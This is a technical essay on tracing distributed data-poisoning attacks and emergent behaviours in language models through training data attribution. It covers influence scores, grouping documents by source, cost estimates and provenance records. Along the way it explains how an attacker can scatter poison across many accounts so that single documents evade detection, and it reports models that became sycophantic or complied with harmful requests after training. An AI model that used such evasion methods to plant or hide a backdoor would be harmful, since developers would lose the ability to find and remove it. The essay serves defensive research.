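Suppose a training set of a million documents includes 5,000 pieces of a poison. Attribution gives every document a score. The true score is 0 for an ordinary document and 0.1 for a piece, but each estimate includes a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer removes the 10,000 documents with the highest scores, about 65 of them will be pieces, compared with about 50 if the developer removes 10,000 at random. Either way, more than 98% of the poison remains.

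Adding up a group's scores works better, for the same reason that weak evidence from many documents adds up. In a group of m documents that includes k pieces, the pieces contribute 0.1k to the total, while the random error in the total is only √m. The table compares the two for different groups.

| Group | Documents | Pieces | Pieces' contribution ÷ random error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A single piece | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
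| One of the attacker's 50 accounts | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| All 50 accounts together | 5,000 | 5,000 | 7.1 |
| A website that hosts all the pieces | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1.6 |
| A topic that includes a few of the pieces | 5,000 | 25 | 0.04 |

If the whole training set came from accounts with 100 documents each, about 1,600 innocent accounts would by chance score as high as one of the attacker's. The attacker's 50 accounts stand out only if the developer has some reason to treat them as one source.

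This calculation assumes the errors are independent. If an attribution method overrates a certain style of writing, adding up the scores of a thousand documents in that style magnifies the error. The developer would need to compare each group with unpoisoned groups of similar text.

Adding up scores can also fail when the behaviour has levelled off. In the simple account of personas given earlier, suppose that each biographical fact multiplies the odds of answering as the figure by five, and that the probability reaches one half at six facts. With fifteen facts, removing any one lowers the probability by about two in a million, but removing all fifteen lowers it from almost 1 to 1 in 15,626. Each fact seems irrelevant on its own, although together they cause the whole effect. In this account, the developer can avoid the problem by using the log-odds as φ instead of the probability, because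 each fact then contributes ln 5 however many others there are.

### Tests on openly harmful data

An ordinary influence function starts from a particular answer, so it tends to find training examples that share the answer's incidental details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, with asides about identity checks and free speech. The training examples that ranked highest were about legal terms, tax relief and food.

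They replaced φ with a measure of how strongly a concept is active inside the model:

φ(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

Here a(x, θ) is the model's activations at one layer when it processes a test question x, and v is the direction that represents the concept, such as "evil". The highest-ranked data was now about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half benign and half bad. The bad halves contained objectionable opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. When the models were retrained without the highest-ranked examples, an AI judge rated them substantially less "evil". Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model more evil than training on everything. On the insecure-code data, a model trained on the full dataset scored about 1 out of 100, and one trained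 on only the selected examples scored roughly ten times higher.

The researchers also tried a much faster method that skips the gradients and measures how strongly each example activates the concept. It did well when the training examples resembled the test questions but sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, which are less directly connected to evil. This weakness would also matter for a distributed poison, whose documents may not activate the concept they are meant to plant. Only a method that follows the effect of training could then detect them.

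Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, 2026) asked whether some harmful examples matter more than others. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and repeated the experiment with advice about cars and education. To calculate influence, they sampled the trained model's answers to 44 questions and had another model rate how harmful each answer was. They then removed part of the data and retrained the model 12 times for each filtering method, varying the random start and the order of examples.

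| Career advice used for training | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---:|
| All of it | about 45% |
| Without a random 20% | about 45% |
| Without the most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Without the least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The scores are informative, but removing the most influential fifth of the data lowered the rate by only five percentage points, because the remaining examples were enough to produce most of the effect. A developer who found and removed the most influential documents in a distributed poisoning attack might see a similarly small improvement.

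The rankings also depended on the model. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for the other two subjects. Removing data according to another model's scores still worked, but less well. A developer therefore can't count on saving money by calculating influence on a small model and applying the results to a large one.

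Both studies tested attribution only on harmful examples that look harmful. When Paulo and colleagues mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, an ordinary safety classifier ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 92% for influence scores. No such classifier exists for the pieces of a distributed poison.

### Blaming the source instead of the example

Two studies of preference training come closer to distributed poisoning because the behaviours they examined arose by accident from real training data. In both, the most useful clue was which model had written the answers.

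Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied OLMo 2 7B, a model trained on 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After this training, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that ended in an innocent formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers represented this change in behaviour as a direction in the model's activations, from a refusal to a harmful answer. They also represented each training pair as a direction, from the rejected answer to the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched that of the behaviour change.

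Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut the rate of harmful answers from 7.6% to 2.9%, while removing 30,000 random pairs cut it only to 6.7%. Twenty language models had written the answers, and some of them accounted for far more than their share of the top-ranked pairs. Removing everything written by the four worst models cut the rate to between 1.2% and 3.3%, depending on the ranking method.

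The group result isn't strictly comparable with the single-pair result. If the 20 models had contributed equally, four of them would have written about 76,000 of the preferred answers, far more than the 30,000 pairs removed in the single-pair test. Many of the highest-ranked pairs were also visibly wrong, because the preferred answer helped with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

The signal was much harder to find in the data for OLMo 3 7B. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and then objected to their correct answers. OLMo 3 gave in and switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases before preference training and 32% after. But only 4% of the training examples had more than one turn, and the researchers found none in which the model gave in to a mistaken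 objection. An AI judge also found that preferred answers agreed with users no more often than rejected ones.

Removing as many as 60,000 pairs ranked highly by Xiao and Aranguri's method had little effect on sycophancy in models trained on this dataset. Training on 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to reproduce the full effect, so a developer could delete more than 70% of the dataset at random without changing the behaviour.

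The source of the answers explained much more. For nearly half the dataset, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers reversed the roles and trained the student to prefer the smaller model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 students trained on answers from different pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

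A developer could have found this cause without identifying any bad examples, by recording which model wrote each answer and testing those models. The swap is impractical as a remedy because it also teaches the student to prefer worse answers. Blank and colleagues instead suggest choosing preferred and rejected answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy. A varied pool of models makes such matches more likely.

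These results are only indirect evidence about distributed poisons. The sycophancy came from a consistent difference between two writers, not from facts that together imply something. Training on the preferred answers alone, without the contrast, produced less than half the increase in sycophancy. The affected pairs also made up a large share of the data, whereas a few thousand web pages would be a small share.

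### Tracing a persona to web pages

Finding the source of a behaviour in pretraining data is harder still. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) began with four models they had made broadly harmful by training them on bad advice. They identified internal features that became more active during this training, and confirmed that strengthening some of them made an unaffected model give harmful answers. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 of these features.

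The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic political blogs. But when the researchers removed web clutter from such documents and fine-tuned models on them, at most 4.6% of the models' answers were harmful. In the run that reached that rate, about a third of the answers were incoherent, and in another run more than four-fifths were. Models fine-tuned on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same documents gave up to 10.8% harmful answers, with only 5% incoherent.

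This ranking shows which documents resemble a persona, but not which ones created it. The models' pretraining data is secret, so the researchers searched a public substitute. They also lacked the resources to test the documents by adding them to pretraining or removing them.

### Whether the methods agree

Different attribution methods may point a developer to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven models. Between them, the methods used gradients, the model's internal activations, text embeddings from a separate model, and shared words.

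One test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time only between methods that used the same kind of information. Among pairs that used different kinds, only shared words and text embeddings exceeded 65%. Correlations between complete rankings were weaker, and often low even among methods that used gradients.

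Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain the models, so the disagreement doesn't show which method is right. But it does mean that a word search, which takes little compute, is a poor way to shortlist documents for an influence function. If documents share few words with the behaviour they cause, the search could discard them before the influence function is applied.

An attribution method can also score well because the responsible training steps are unusual. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a small model through reinforcement learning, by rewarding it for answering one nonsense word with another. The planted rewards made the gradients larger, so ranking the training steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, found the responsible steps more than four times as often as chance. This ranking matched or beat the best method aimed at the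 behaviour in two of three training runs. The pieces of a distributed poison are meant to look ordinary, so developers shouldn't rely on an attribution method that has passed only tests in which the responsible steps stand out.

### The cost for a pretraining corpus

Xiao and Aranguri report the cost of ranking their 378,341 pairs for one behaviour. If the cost grew in proportion to the number of documents, ranking the 260 million documents in the imagined corpus from earlier would cost about 690 times as much.

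| Method | 378,341 pairs | 260 million documents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matching activations | $30 | $21,000 |
| Matching gradients | $320 | $220,000 |
| Having a language model read the data | $500 | $340,000 |

These are rough estimates for a model with 7 billion parameters, and documents may be longer or shorter than the pairs. The gradient method also covered only the small set of weights that LoRA trains, whereas pretraining changes all of them. For a corpus the size of the main *Olmo 3* dataset, the gradient method would cost about $5 million, and more for a larger model.

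The developer can compute the gradients once, store them, and compare each new behaviour with the stored gradients. Nautiyal compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers. At two bytes per number, storing 260 million gradients in this form would take about 34 terabytes.

Retraining to check the ranking may cost more than producing it. Each of the main pretraining runs by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, which would cost about $50,000 at the price Xiao and Aranguri assume. Paulo and colleagues used twelve runs for each filter. Twelve runs with a model the size of Tice and colleagues' would cost about $600,000.

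### Knowing the behaviour first

An influence function needs a φ, so the developer must already have noticed the behaviour and be able to produce it. The method therefore can't trace a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. Xiao and Aranguri partly avoid this problem. They took the changes that training had made to the model's answers to random user requests, compared them with random samples of the training pairs, and grouped the changes that seemed to come from similar pairs. The groups included longer replies to greetings, a new habit of putting titles in bold, and the compliance with harmful requests. They hadn't specified any of these in advance, but a person still had to decide which groups were worrying. This approach would probably miss a trait that rarely shows in answers to ordinary requests.

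Once the developer knows the trait, searching the training data for related documents may be simpler than attribution. In *Phantom Transfer*, an AI judge that knew what to look for picked out every example in the dataset of harmless facts about Hitler. A developer whose model has started to answer as a particular person could search for documents that match that person's life. This search would also return biographies that were not part of the attack, and it would miss a preference that spreads through wording instead of meaning. Attribution could then help separate the documents that affected the model from those that are only about the same subject.

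### Records of where documents came from

Provenance records list where each document came from. For web text, they could include the site, the account that posted it, the dates of posting and collection, and the supplier if the developer bought the data. For synthetic text, they should include the model that wrote it and the instructions it received. The developer can then add up influence scores by any of these categories, or retrain without a suspicious source.

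Missing records can prevent even a simple investigation. Blank and colleagues wanted to check whether sycophantic writers explained the results for another model, Tülu 3, but they couldn't calculate the writers' average sycophancy because the published dataset doesn't list which model wrote each answer.

Data cleaning can destroy useful records. If a developer removes duplicates and keeps the address of only one copy, nobody can later see that 50 new accounts posted the same text in the same week. Keeping the addresses and dates of the discarded copies would take little space and could link accounts that otherwise seem unrelated.

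If an attacker spreads the pieces over many accounts and sites, the developer has to try many ways of grouping the documents, and the more it tries, the more groups will look suspicious by chance. Retraining without a suspected group can show whether that group caused the trait, but only if the retrained model is large enough to infer the trait from the pieces.
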